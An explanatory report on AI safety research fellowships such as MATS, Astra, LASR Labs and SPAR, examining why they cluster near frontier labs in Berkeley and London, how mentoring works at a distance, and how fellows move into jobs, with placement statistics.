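# Why AI Safety Training and Fellowship Programs Cluster near Frontier Labs

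## What are these programs, and where do they take place?

AI safety fellowships are programs, usually two to six months long, in which people do research on AI safety under the guidance of someone who already works in the field. AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. AI safety researchers work at universities, nonprofits, government institutes and frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general AI models.

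More than 20 AI safety research fellowships have launched over the past few years. In an April 2026 post, Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run such programs, expected the fellowships to take in between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows during 2026 (*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists.*). Many of the best-known programs bring their fellows to Berkeley, California, or to London, where many AI safety organizations, researchers and shared offices are close together.

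A fellow (some programs say "scholar" or "mentee") works on a project that a mentor sets or guides. The mentor is an established researcher who usually has a job elsewhere, often at a frontier lab, and may have only an hour a week for mentoring. Several programs therefore also employ research managers, who meet fellows regularly, keep projects moving and help with career plans. Most of the in-person programs pay a stipend and cover some or all travel, housing and meal costs. Formal entry requirements are low. Anthropic, for instance, tells applicants to its fellowship that they need no PhD, earlier machine learning experience or published papers. Places are still scarce, and some programs admit fewer than one applicant in twenty.

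### One fellow's path through MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Since late 2021, 631 researchers have taken part, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. In 2026, MATS moved to three cohorts a year. The first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks and finished on December 4, and the winter cohort that follows will run for twelve.

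The application process for that winter cohort, which starts on January 19, 2027, began in August 2026, according to the timetable in MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Applicants first filled out a form on which they picked one or more tracks, or broad areas of research. MATS has seven tracks: empirical work, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding organizations or building up the field. Applicants who passed this stage then applied to streams within their tracks. Each stream has its own research agenda and one or more mentors who lead it. MATS compares applying to a stream to applying to a PhD supervisor, and doesn't limit how many streams a person may apply to.

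The next stage depends on the mentor. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page lists interviews, work tests, coding assessments and writing samples as possible steps. Streams and applicants then rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer. Offers for the winter cohort went out in November.

The main MATS program is full-time, at 40 hours a week for twelve weeks. MATS pays fellows $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, and provides travel, housing, office space, and weekday lunches and dinners. Most fellows work from Berkeley. Those who choose London typically want to sit near their mentor or prefer the UK to the US.

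MATS promises fellows at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages on Slack, but arrangements vary by stream. Anthropic's mentors run their stream jointly. They pitch projects at the start, fellows try some out for about a week, and from the second week each fellow has a project and a primary mentor. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, work in ARC's Berkeley office. They often get two or three hours a week with their mentor and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and will not debug code, according to the stream description MATS published.

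The research manager meets most fellows weekly and helps with strategy, obstacles and coordination. Fellows submit a research plan around the midpoint and present their work at a symposium at the end.

Fellows who want to continue can then apply for an extension of 6 or 12 months, which comes with a stipend, housing and money for computing. Applicants need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied. MATS still encourages fellows to work from a hub during the extension, and adds Washington, D.C., to the existing hubs in Berkeley and London, but they may work from anywhere if their mentor agrees.

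### Where the labs are

Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is based in King's Cross, London, but many of its researchers work in and around Google's headquarters in Mountain View, south of San Francisco.

Berkeley is a separate city across the bay from San Francisco, roughly half an hour by train from the center of San Francisco. None of the three labs has its head office there, but Berkeley has independent organizations, including ARC and MATS, and a large shared workplace called Constellation. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* page, over 100 researchers work on Constellation's focus areas, and its Astra program advertises more than 300 visits a week from experts. A fellow in Berkeley therefore works near the San Francisco labs but not inside one, among people from nonprofits, universities, think tanks and the labs themselves.

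London's counterpart is the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch, a few kilometers from Google DeepMind. Its tenants include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. The training program ARENA also uses the building, and lists five other programs and events for developing researchers there.

### The main programs

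Constellation runs two fellowships of its own. The Visiting Fellowship is for researchers who already work full time on AI safety and want to spend three to six months in Berkeley. They continue their existing work, and Constellation pays for their housing, travel and meals but gives no stipend. Astra is for people who want to move into the field. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, fellows receive $8,400 a month, up to $15,000 a month for computing, and weekly meetings with both a mentor and a research manager.

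Anthropic and OpenAI both offer their fellows workspace in the same Berkeley building, run by Constellation. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week in the US, and Anthropic names Constellation as its recruiting partner and the operator of the workspace. OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot, with desks at Constellation and a Constellation address for questions. The mentor list in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* also includes Anthropic and OpenAI researchers, marked with asterisks, who take part through their own company's fellowship.

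Three of the London programs, LASR Labs, Pivotal and ARENA, share LISA. At LASR Labs, teams of three or four write a paper together over 13 weeks, with an outside supervisor and support from LASR's staff. Pivotal is closer to MATS in form, with one mentor per fellow and a research manager. Its organizers, Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), report in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* that they accept around 3% of applicants. ARENA is a taught course in machine learning engineering, so it falls outside a strict definition of a fellowship, but it supplies participants to the other programs. Its spring 2026 round drew 571 applications, and 27 people started.

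GovAI, a research institute for AI policy, has its own London office. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, its fellows spend their first two weeks surveying the field before settling on a research question. GovAI runs a parallel fellowship in Washington, D.C., on the same dates.

Two of the programs in the table below take place entirely online. Kairos runs SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs fellows with mentors for three months. SPAR described its spring 2026 round, which had more than 130 projects, as the largest of any AI safety research fellowship up to then. In AI Safety Camp, participants join teams around projects that the organizers have already selected. Its tenth edition received 405 applications for 32 projects.

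TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is a regional program, meaning it meets in person outside the Bay Area and London. It teaches ARENA's material on Saturdays to people in Asia-Pacific cities who work or study during the week. Participants gather in their own city and are taught remotely. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* lists the twelve cities, from Auckland to Delhi, that the organizers aimed for in the second round of 2026. The first round had accepted about 75 people in six cities when *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* advertised the last nine places.

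A summary on Longterm Wiki lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, which would make it the program's largest. These figures are second-hand, so the program's size remains uncertain, and the autumn cohort may well have differed.

| Program (organizer) | City | Newest cohort | Size | Rule on place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley, London | Autumn 2026, 10 weeks; winter 2027, 12 weeks | 120 in summer 2026 | In person preferred; remote case by case | MATS; Longterm Wiki |
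| Astra Fellowship (Constellation) | Berkeley; London for UK-based fellows | September 2026 to February 2027 | Not given | In person; remote in rare cases | Constellation |
| Visiting Fellowship (Constellation) | Berkeley | Fall 2026, 3–6 months | Not given | In person, about 3 days a week or more; no remote option | Constellation |
| Anthropic Fellows (Anthropic, with Constellation) | Berkeley, London | January 2027, 4 months | Over 200 in total since early 2025 | Remote possible within the US, UK or Canada | Anthropic |
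| OpenAI Safety Fellowship (OpenAI, with Constellation) | Berkeley | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 | Not given | Desk or remote, as the fellow prefers | OpenAI |
| LASR Labs | London | January to April 2027, 13 weeks | Not given; teams of 3–4 | In person | LASR Labs |
| Pivotal | London | June to August 2026, 9 weeks | About 25 | In person | Häberli and colleagues |
| ARENA | London | October to November 2026, 4–5 weeks | About 30 | In person | ARENA |
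| GovAI Fellowship | London | January to April 2027, 3 months | Not given | In person; adjustments for some senior candidates | GovAI |
| SPAR (Kairos) | None | Spring 2026, 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Well over 500 expected in a later 2026 round | Remote | SPAR; Kairos |
| AI Safety Camp | None | January to April 2026, 3 months | Up to 40 projects planned | Remote | AI Safety Camp |
| TARA | Asia-Pacific cities | Second round of 2026, 14 weeks, Saturdays | About 75 in the first round | In person in the home city | Broeren; Kyriacos |

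The list is not complete. ERA, for example, runs a ten-week fellowship with its own office and research managers in Cambridge, England, near London.

### How strictly programs insist on attendance

Programs described as "in person" vary in how much attendance they require. Constellation's Visiting Fellowship is at the strict end. It does not allow remote participation, and it expects fellows to work from the Berkeley office at least three days a week on average. Constellation says that working in person with the other researchers there is one of the main benefits of the fellowship. The requirement makes sense for a program that pays no stipend and sets no project, because access to the office is most of what it offers.

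MATS prefers fellows to attend in person but makes exceptions, depending mainly on what the mentor wants. It says many mentors are open to remote work, especially for fellows with family or other obligations. Its winter call for applications is slightly stricter, offering the remote option to "exceptional candidates." Astra similarly allows remote participation only in rare cases. MATS still urges fellows to come, saying that daily contact with the cohort and others in the field is a core part of the experience.

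OpenAI lets fellows choose between a desk in Berkeley and remote work. Anthropic also accepts remote fellows, but they must be in the US, the UK or Canada and have permission to work there. It asks applicants whether they could work from Berkeley or London for all or part of the time.

The labs' own programs are, a little surprisingly, among the most flexible about where fellows work. OpenAI gives its fellows no access to internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows work mainly with public interfaces and openly available models, so fellows have little need to be near either lab to use its private models or tools. Neither company's announcement offers fellows a desk in its headquarters. Anthropic's mentors visit the shared workspaces in Berkeley and London.

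### How strong the clustering is

The programs are strongly clustered. Nine of the twelve in the table are based in Berkeley or London, and the exceptions are SPAR, AI Safety Camp and TARA. However, the table covers only part of a field of more than 20 research fellowships, and it overrepresents the well-known ones.

The nine programs are also not fully independent of one another. Four of them (Astra, the Visiting Fellowship and the two lab programs) share the Constellation office, and three (LASR Labs, Pivotal and ARENA) share the LISA office. A new program can easily move into a shared office that already has desks, meals and guest speakers. These seven programs are therefore weaker evidence of a city's merits than seven separate decisions to settle there would be.

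Counting participants gives a different result. Some time after the April estimate, Kairos wrote that it expected to accept well over 500 people in the current round of SPAR, which is remote. That is almost three times the combined size of the most recent cohorts with a known size at MATS (120), Pivotal (25) and ARENA (30). It would also be at least a fifth of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected for the year. Kairos attributes the growth to deliberately choosing programs that cost little for each additional participant, which is much easier when participants don't need housing or desks.

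Headcount overstates the size of the remote programs, however, because SPAR projects typically take 5 to 20 hours a week, while MATS fellows work 40. Five hundred people at SPAR's hours do as much work in a week as roughly 60 to 250 people working full time. No published figure shows where in that range most projects fall, so a SPAR round could be well below the 175 or somewhat above it. The count outside the hubs also leaves out AI Safety Camp and TARA, and the hub count leaves out six programs that give no cohort size.

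The two groups also overlap. Kairos and Constellation describe a usual route into research that runs from BlueDot's courses through ARENA, SPAR and MATS to a first job, so one person can be counted in several programs' totals. Naci Cankaya, a physicist by training who now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, researched AI hardware with one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS. Of the 26 people who completed ARENA's spring 2026 course, eight came from AI safety work or other fellowships.

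Fellows in remote programs may still live near a hub. A SPAR fellow may live in Berkeley, for example, while a MATS fellow may have permission to work from home in another country. AI Safety Camp says it has hosted researchers outside the Bay Area and London over ten editions, but it doesn't say what share of its participants they were. The available figures cover how many people a program admits and where it has desks, so they are only a rough guide to where fellows spend the program.

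## Do fellows need to be in the same city as their mentors?

The simplest argument for running programs in Berkeley and London is that the mentors already work there. Few people have the experience to supervise AI safety research, and many of them work full-time at frontier labs and mentor in addition to their jobs. If the fellows are nearby, a mentor can meet several of them in one visit, or stop by to look at an odd result, without losing much of the working day. A program in a distant city would have to fly its mentors in, do without those meetings, or settle for less experienced mentors.

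Mentors' time is scarce. For *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues surveyed the mentors of a cohort of 63 fellows. Of these mentors, 95% said that time for one more fellow would have come out of their own projects, and 20% said it would have come out of their time with other fellows. Programs also share some mentors. At least five researchers have been on the mentor lists of both MATS and Astra: one from Anthropic and four from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing a catastrophe even if they try to.

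### Who the mentors work for

MATS's *Summer 2026* page confirms Longterm Wiki's figure of 100 mentors for that cohort. Of 34 mentors counted on MATS's pages for individual streams and tracks, 13 (38%) are at frontier labs. Eleven of the 13 make up the San Francisco Bay Area stream on MATS's *Anthropic* page. The other two, Arthur Conmy and Victoria Krakovna, are in London. Conmy is an Anthropic researcher with a separate stream on MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, and Krakovna is in the stream on MATS's *Google DeepMind* page.

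Of the 21 mentors who work elsewhere, 11 are in Redwood's stream, which is also in the Bay Area according to MATS's *Redwood Research* page. MATS doesn't give a program location in its profiles of the other ten, who work mainly on biosecurity or on building organizations. Three of them work at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and the other seven each have a different employer.

The 34 are only about a third of a cohort the size of last summer's, and they aren't a random sample, since 23 of them are from Anthropic or Redwood. So the true share from frontier labs could be well above or below 38%.

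Astra's list is easier to count, although it is for the cohort that started in January 2026, not the latest one. Constellation named 45 mentors, of whom three (7%) worked at frontier labs, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. All three were among the 11 mentors for empirical research. None of the 34 strategy and governance mentors worked at a lab, and 13 came from Coefficient Giving.

LASR Labs, in London, lists nine supervisors from its current and previous cohorts. Two work at Google DeepMind, one at both Google DeepMind and another institution, and one at both Anthropic and another institution. Three more are from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI.

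| Program | Mentors counted | At frontier labs | Largest other groups | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 34, from stream and track pages | 13 (38%) | Redwood 11, Coefficient Giving 3 | Bay Area 22, London 2, not stated 10 |
| Astra | 45, January 2026 cohort | 3 (7%) | Coefficient Giving 13, Redwood 5, Safe AI Forum 5 | Not stated |
| LASR Labs | 9, current and previous cohorts | 2 (22%), or 4 (44%) with joint affiliations | UK AISI 3 | Not stated |

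Frontier labs therefore supply a large minority of the mentors for technical research and very few for policy and strategy. In all three counts, most mentors work somewhere else. That weakens the argument as a reason to be near the labs in particular, but it leaves the case for Berkeley fairly strong, because Redwood is in the Bay Area too. (Redwood may of course be there partly because the labs are.)

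MATS's streams are more geographically spread out than the mentors in the table. Of the fifteen location labels on a list of winter 2027 streams, six are for the Bay Area, five for London and four for Washington, D.C. MATS's main program is in Berkeley and London, so fellows in the Washington streams presumably either work away from both main offices or have a mentor in another city.

### What mentors and research managers do each week

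MATS promises fellows at least one hour a week with their mentor. In the winter 2023-24 survey, fellows reported a median of 2.0 hours of communication with their mentor each week and an average of 3.0. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, so a typical fellow does nearly all of the work without the mentor.

The hour itself takes many forms:

- In one stream on AI control, which is Redwood's kind of research, the mentor and fellow go through the fellow's research log for an hour. The mentor likes daily updates on Slack and usually replies within two days.
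- Conmy meets fellows as a group for an hour a week, and often schedules extra meetings to see how they are doing.
- A mentor in mathematical theory offers an hour alone with each fellow plus a two-hour group meeting, which outside collaborators may join.
- In a stream on detecting AI agents that secretly work against their users, everyone works on the same project and joins two 60-minute calls a week, according to MATS.
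- A mentor who models pandemics offers 30 to 60 minutes. A postdoc or PhD student from the same research group also gives feedback about once a week, MATS notes.

At Pivotal Research, fellows likewise hear from both their mentor and their research manager every week.

MATS developed its version of the research manager's job in autumn 2023, in a trial with Ethan Perez, who now mentors in the Anthropic stream. A MATS coordinator for London held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of Perez's fellows. The coordinator asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the fellow needed more computing power and whether they had feedback for Perez. The answers went into a weekly report. Perez said the notes provided "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins." MATS made research management its main form of staff support the following winter.

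Of the 56 fellows who completed that winter's final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. The median fellow estimated that the meetings had increased what they accomplished by 10%, and the median mentor estimated a gain of four productive hours over the ten weeks. These gains are small, and people aren't very good at estimating them. But when Rocket and colleagues asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time themselves, 57% answered "probably not." Without a research manager, those mentors' fellows would probably not have had this kind of help.

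The job has since grown. MATS now lists productivity coaching and help with applications and publications among the things a research manager may do.

### How much of this needs a shared room?

Very little of a mentor's work requires being in the same city as the fellow. Weekly calls, Slack threads, comments on drafts and a research manager's written reports all work at any distance. Pivotal, which requires its fellows to be in London, has said that most mentoring happens online.

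A nearby program saves mentors time compared with traveling to a distant one, but not necessarily compared with a video call. A mentor who takes the half-hour train from San Francisco to Berkeley for a one-hour meeting spends two hours on it, while a call to a fellow in Boston takes one. Proximity saves time only if the mentor was coming to the building anyway, or if meeting in person achieves something that a call can't.

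Time zones are a better practical reason for fellows to be near their mentors. When it is 9 a.m. in San Francisco, it is usually 5 p.m. in London, so a fellow in London who gets stuck in the morning may wait all day for a reply from California. Several MATS mentors promise to answer within a day, which is manageable for a considered question but slow for a bug. A similar time zone is enough to avoid this delay, though, so a fellow in Vancouver would have no more trouble than one in Berkeley.

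ARC comes closest to requiring fellows to work in person with their mentors, because it hosts fellows in its own office. But in summer 2026 it said it might also take a fellow based in London.

Research judgment may be the hardest thing to teach at a distance, since much of it comes from watching an experienced person work. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, runs a stream that begins online. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) announced a five-week online phase for about 32 people, followed by 12 weeks in person for about eight of them. In the winter 2023-24 version, Nanda did research live in front of the online group, and participants programmed in pairs and then spent two weeks on a research sprint. Nanda chose 10 of the 30 based mainly on the sprint. So a mentor can demonstrate research online and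 judge people well enough there to choose whom to supervise. The main program is still in person, though, and the first phase may be online mostly because of its size.

Fellows' comments on remote mentors were mixed. In the winter 2023-24 survey, one fellow with a remote mentor described weekly meetings of 20 to 30 minutes near the end of the program and almost no help on Slack. Another called it a "huge value add" to talk through ideas with a mentor who was present only virtually. Both comments are about how much attention the mentor gave, which distance may affect but doesn't determine. Only five of the 63 fellows were fully remote, far too few for a useful comparison.

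MATS's rules suggest that its mentors disagree about whether fellows need to be nearby. MATS says it leaves remote participation largely to the mentor, and that for winter 2027 the mentor's preference also determines whether a fellow gets a desk in Berkeley or London. Some fellows choose London to be near their mentor, so at least some pairs value being together, though MATS doesn't say how many fellows choose it for that reason and how many simply prefer the UK. Still, leaving the decision to each mentor suggests that good mentoring doesn't require a shared city.

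The extension phase is better evidence because fellows moved while their projects continued. The main program in winter 2023-24 took place in Berkeley. Of the 36 fellows MATS accepted for the extension, 56% worked from London, 11% stayed in Berkeley, and the remaining third worked remotely. Their mentors continued to support them, though less often. Unless most of the mentors lived in London or moved there too, many of these pairs must have worked at a distance.

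MATS estimates that the extension now makes up about 60% of fellows' time in the program. But fellows had already had ten weeks to get to know their mentors, and MATS expects them to work more independently by then. The extension is therefore good evidence that a mentor and fellow can keep working together at a distance, but weaker evidence that they could start that way.

Other programs also mix locations. Häberli and colleagues report that the mentors for Pivotal's summer 2026 cohort in London included researchers from Redwood. Redwood's own MATS stream is in the Bay Area. Gary Abel, chief scientist of the biosecurity company Fourth Eon, has mentored for SPAR, which is remote, and for both MATS and Cambridge-based ERA. Abel is only one example, though, and doesn't work at a lab.

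The labs' own fellowships are more informative on that point because Anthropic and OpenAI have the most direct interest in protecting their researchers' time. Both accept remote fellows.

### Are there too few mentors or too many?

MATS has had more would-be mentors than it needs, which suggests that mentors are less scarce than people assume when they argue for Berkeley. For the winter 2024-25 program, it received applications from 87 would-be mentors who together expected to take 223 fellows, and it had room for about 80. According to a comment under MATS's account of the process, 115 applied for the following summer.

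The criteria MATS describes for choosing mentors from the 87 applicants, and for deciding how many fellows each could have, don't include where the applicant lived. Twelve advisors from nonprofits, labs' safety teams, think tanks and grantmakers rated applicants from 1 to 10 and recommended how many fellows each should have. The median applicant received ratings from four advisors. MATS accepted applicants who averaged about 7 or more, and some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It ended up with 38 mentors. Ratings, past fellows' feedback and research managers' views all affected how many fellows a mentor could have.

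Yet when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, a shortage of senior people who could supervise others emerged as a major bottleneck for technical organizations. According to the interviewees, a senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before quality drops, and an organization that hires too fast can overwhelm its supervisors. Many organizations therefore hire only people who need little supervision. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, presents the results as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

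The two findings are compatible, because mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee. At the median of two hours a week, a mentor gives a fellow 24 hours over a twelve-week program. MATS pays the stipend and finds the housing, and a research manager handles much of the day-to-day support. If the match is poor, it ends after three months. An employer takes on a salary with no end date and needs someone to direct the new person's work every week, usually within a larger team. Money doesn't remove the limit, since the interviewees described it as holding even where funding exists. (Some larger organizations had the opposite trouble: they had the capacity to supervise more people, but internal limits on headcount kept them from hiring.)

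Many mentors also don't yet have the supervising experience that employers are short of. Mentoring experience was among the benefits mentors reported most often in the winter 2023-24 survey. One mentor expected the program to speed up their growth as a mentor by three to six months, and planned to take two or three interns the next summer rather than the one or two they might otherwise have taken. Fellowships help mentors like this become supervisors, which should slowly ease the shortage.

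Mentors also take on fewer fellows than they say they will. The figure of 223 is the total number of fellows that prospective mentors expected to take when they applied. When MATS tried to fill its 80 places, some accepted mentors took fewer fellows than it offered them. MATS gave more fellows to other mentors and turned to its waiting list, but still finished with 77.

MATS's account of its limits contains a similar tension. Rocket and colleagues quote MATS's view that mentor time is its limiting constraint, but also explain that in winter 2023-24 it lacked the funding to admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted. Both can be true if MATS is short of time with the mentors it rates most highly. A program that wants those few people has a reason to go where they are, or at least to suit their preferences. One that would accept any competent mentor has far more choice, because MATS turned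 down more than half of the people who offered to mentor for it in winter 2024-25. MATS gives no breakdown of where the people it turned down lived, so it is unclear how many could have supported an in-person program in another city.

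## How does a fellowship lead to a job in AI safety?

A fellowship leads to a job mainly because an employer, or someone employers trust, watches the candidate work for several months. Mentors can do most of that over video calls. If jobs are a reason to hold programs in Berkeley and London, some other step toward getting one must go better there.

### Why employers want to see the work first

The employers whom Teichman interviewed for MATS in late 2025 were short of people to supervise new staff, so a bad hire took up time they couldn't spare. They also had trouble predicting who would need a lot of supervision. Academic references rarely helped, because "every professor says their students are brilliant." Employers relied most on having worked with the candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation, and trusted these more than credentials, interviews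 or even publications.

MATS's selection data suggests that they are right to distrust written applications. In an unsigned analysis, MATS (2026) compared what fellows had submitted when they applied with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but had almost nothing to do with how mentors rated the people who did. (All of these people had already passed a demanding selection, which makes any test look less useful than it is.)

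The route from a fellowship to a job usually has five steps:

1. The applicant gets into a fellowship. References matter even here. MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organization was a stronger sign of success than any other type of reference, and Anthropic also checks references when people apply for its fellowship.
2. The fellow carries out a project while the mentor watches. Over a few months the mentor learns how fast the fellow works, how clearly they write, and whether they can tell a promising experiment from a dull one.
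3. The mentor's organization hires the fellow, or the mentor recommends the fellow to another employer.
4. The employer interviews the fellow, often more than once.
5. The fellow takes the job, and moves if the employer wants staff in the office.

Several Astra fellows have gone on to work at their mentors' organizations. Aryan Bhatt worked with a mentor from Redwood, later joined Redwood and now runs a team there. Michael Chen worked with METR, a group that tests what AI models can do, and joined its policy team straight after the fellowship. Constellation chose to advertise these cases, so they may not be typical. It expects many Astra fellows to end up at organizations that take part in the program, and helps others find openings elsewhere.

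Some MATS streams come close to a trial period for a job. In the stream described on MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page, fellows investigate grants with their mentor, process incoming proposals and talk to potential grantees. By the end, Coefficient Giving has seen them do much of the work it would hire them for.

Alumni give references less weight than employers do. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46%) replied. Since MATS, 54% had applied for a job and passed the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. When asked how MATS had helped in these hiring rounds, 49% cited better research or technical skills and 38% cited achievements that employers could easily recognize. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 of 123 respondents named skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference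 from their mentor. But candidates rarely learn why they were hired, so they may well underrate a mentor's private reference.

Employers interviewed by MATS said a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, which is an argument for the extension phase. Some employers instead wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. They also wanted mentors to fill out a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, which would make it easier to compare fellows who had worked with different mentors.

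Fellowships are best at demonstrating the skills of the kind of researcher employers most want at the moment. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS calls these people "iterators." They advance an existing line of research through experiments, as many fellows do for their mentors. Kidd says organizations with about 10 to 30 staff instead most want "amplifiers," who manage people and projects. A fellow who spends three months on one project has little chance to show that skill. The organizations MATS interviewed also expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, so good execution alone may soon matter less to employers.

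### Which steps need a shared city?

A mentor can recommend a fellow in Nairobi as easily as one in Berkeley, and the recommendation counts as much as long as the employer knows the mentor. To get a useful reference, a fellow needs a well-known mentor who has had enough time to form an opinion of them.

A mentor can observe a fellow's work from anywhere, but in a shared office other people can also get to know the fellow, and some of them are hiring. ARENA's figures give a rough idea of how often this quickly leads to a hiring process. On the last day of its spring 2026 course, two of the 26 participants said they were in a hiring process that had come directly from being at ARENA or LISA. In the previous round, ARENA counted one of 29. That makes three of 55 people, or about 5%, after roughly five weeks in London. The office's true effect could be larger, because an introduction can take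 months to lead to an application, or smaller, because participants may have been crediting the course as much as the office.

According to MATS's interviews, which included fewer governance employers than technical ones, many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't understand how government works. The employers advised putting fellows directly into policy work, for example through congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. That is a reason to hold a program in a capital city such as London rather than in Berkeley.

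Location matters most once a fellow has a job offer. In its advertisement for the fellowships starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic said it expected permanent staff to spend at least 25% of their time in one of its offices. It couldn't sponsor visas for fellows, but it does sponsor them for many employees. A remote fellow in Montreal could therefore impress Anthropic from home and move only after receiving an offer.

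When MATS surveyed fellows at the end of its 2024 extension phase, between 30% and 50% of the 16 respondents raised concerns about visas or location, including the lack of openings outside the Bay Area. A lack of openings elsewhere is a good reason to be willing to live near San Francisco after a fellowship, but a weaker reason to spend the fellowship there, unless a few months in the city make it easier to move later.

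### What the programs report

LASR Labs reports the highest placement rate, 90%, followed by Astra and MATS at about 80% each. Anthropic reports a lower share, over 35%, but counts only people who joined Anthropic. Häberli and colleagues list employers of Pivotal's alumni but don't give a placement rate.

| Program | Result | Out of whom | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Previous cohorts; number not given | About January 2026 | Anthropic |
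| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety | Past cohorts; more than 200 fellows had taken part in all | Autumn 2026 | Anthropic |
| Astra | Over 80% work full-time in AI safety | First cohort; size not given | Undated, on the January 2026 cohort's page | Constellation |
| MATS | 80% work on AI safety or security | Alumni who finished before 2025; number not given | Autumn 2025 | MATS |
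| MATS | 49% employed or interning in alignment or control; 29% doing alignment research independently | 72 respondents from the first four programs | 2024 | MATS |
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Previous cohorts; number not given | About September 2026 | LASR Labs |
| Pivotal | No rate given | 129 alumni of seven cohorts | April 2026 | Häberli and colleagues |
| ARENA | 6 had full-time jobs agreed, all before the course began | 26 participants | June 2026 | ARENA |

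Anthropic's two figures measure different things. Some people turn down offers, so the lower figure needn't mean that newer fellows are doing worse. The figures may also cover very different numbers of people. Anthropic planned a first cohort of only 10 to 15 fellows, so "over 40%" could be as few as five to seven people. The newer figure would mean more than 70 hires if all 200 fellows had finished the program. The real number may be lower because some were probably still in it, but it is still a lot of people for one employer to hire from one fellowship.

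MATS's 80% could include many people without an employer. In the 2024 survey, MATS got a similar total, 78%, by adding the 49% with a job or internship to the 29% doing independent research. It doesn't say whether it calculated the newer figure the same way. It also doesn't say how many alumni work at frontier labs. It reports that more than 200 work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, several nonprofits "and more," so the labs could employ almost any share of them.

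The 90% from LASR Labs is hard to interpret for a different reason, since people who "have gone on to work" in AI safety may since have left it. LASR Labs also mentions alumni who kept working with their supervisors or are doing AI safety research in a PhD, and it's unclear how many of them the 90% includes. Constellation at least specifies that Astra's alumni are working full-time now, but without the size of the first cohort, we can't tell how many people the 80% represents.

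ARENA gives the clearest account of job outcomes, and its numbers are the least flattering. None of the six jobs it reported for spring 2026 could have resulted from the course. At the end of two earlier rounds, it counted eight and then four participants with confirmed offers, but both figures include people continuing in work they already had. However, ARENA is a short course that feeds into other programs, so most of its effect on careers would come later.

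One outside count comes close to the programs' own. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, and estimates that around 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This is fairly weak confirmation, because Clay judged by eye who was working in AI safety, without a formal definition. The profiles also came only from people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and some of them were still in the program.

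Clay also found that 11% of the 647 had done another fellowship afterward. The share was 7% for MATS, 15% for Pivotal and 20% for ERA. Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places where its alumni have gone to work. For these people, the first fellowship led to another temporary position rather than a job, though that position may have been a useful step toward one.

### Do fellows near the labs get jobs at the labs?

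MATS's 2024 extension phase is the best evidence against the idea that proximity leads to a lab job. It ran from April to July with 36 fellows, many of whom worked from London. The cohort also visited Google DeepMind's London offices, where fellows could pitch their projects to safety researchers, probably the most direct way to use a nearby lab.

About five months after the extension, MATS heard back from 18 of the fellows. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. A third were independent researchers, 22% were doing PhDs, and 17% (three people) had no paid position. One had co-founded a research organization, Decode Research. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and then done so, although many had wanted to and several had tried. One fellow joined a lab, but in a technical role outside safety. At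 least one who had aimed for a lab was unemployed.

Mentors had been much more optimistic. Rocket and colleagues report that at the end of the main program that spring, mentors judged that 41% of 56 fellows could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. At that rate, about seven of the 18 who replied to the follow-up could have gotten one. But mentors were judging ability, and a lab can easily have more capable applicants than openings. Five months is also short for a job search, and the 18 who didn't reply may have done better or worse.

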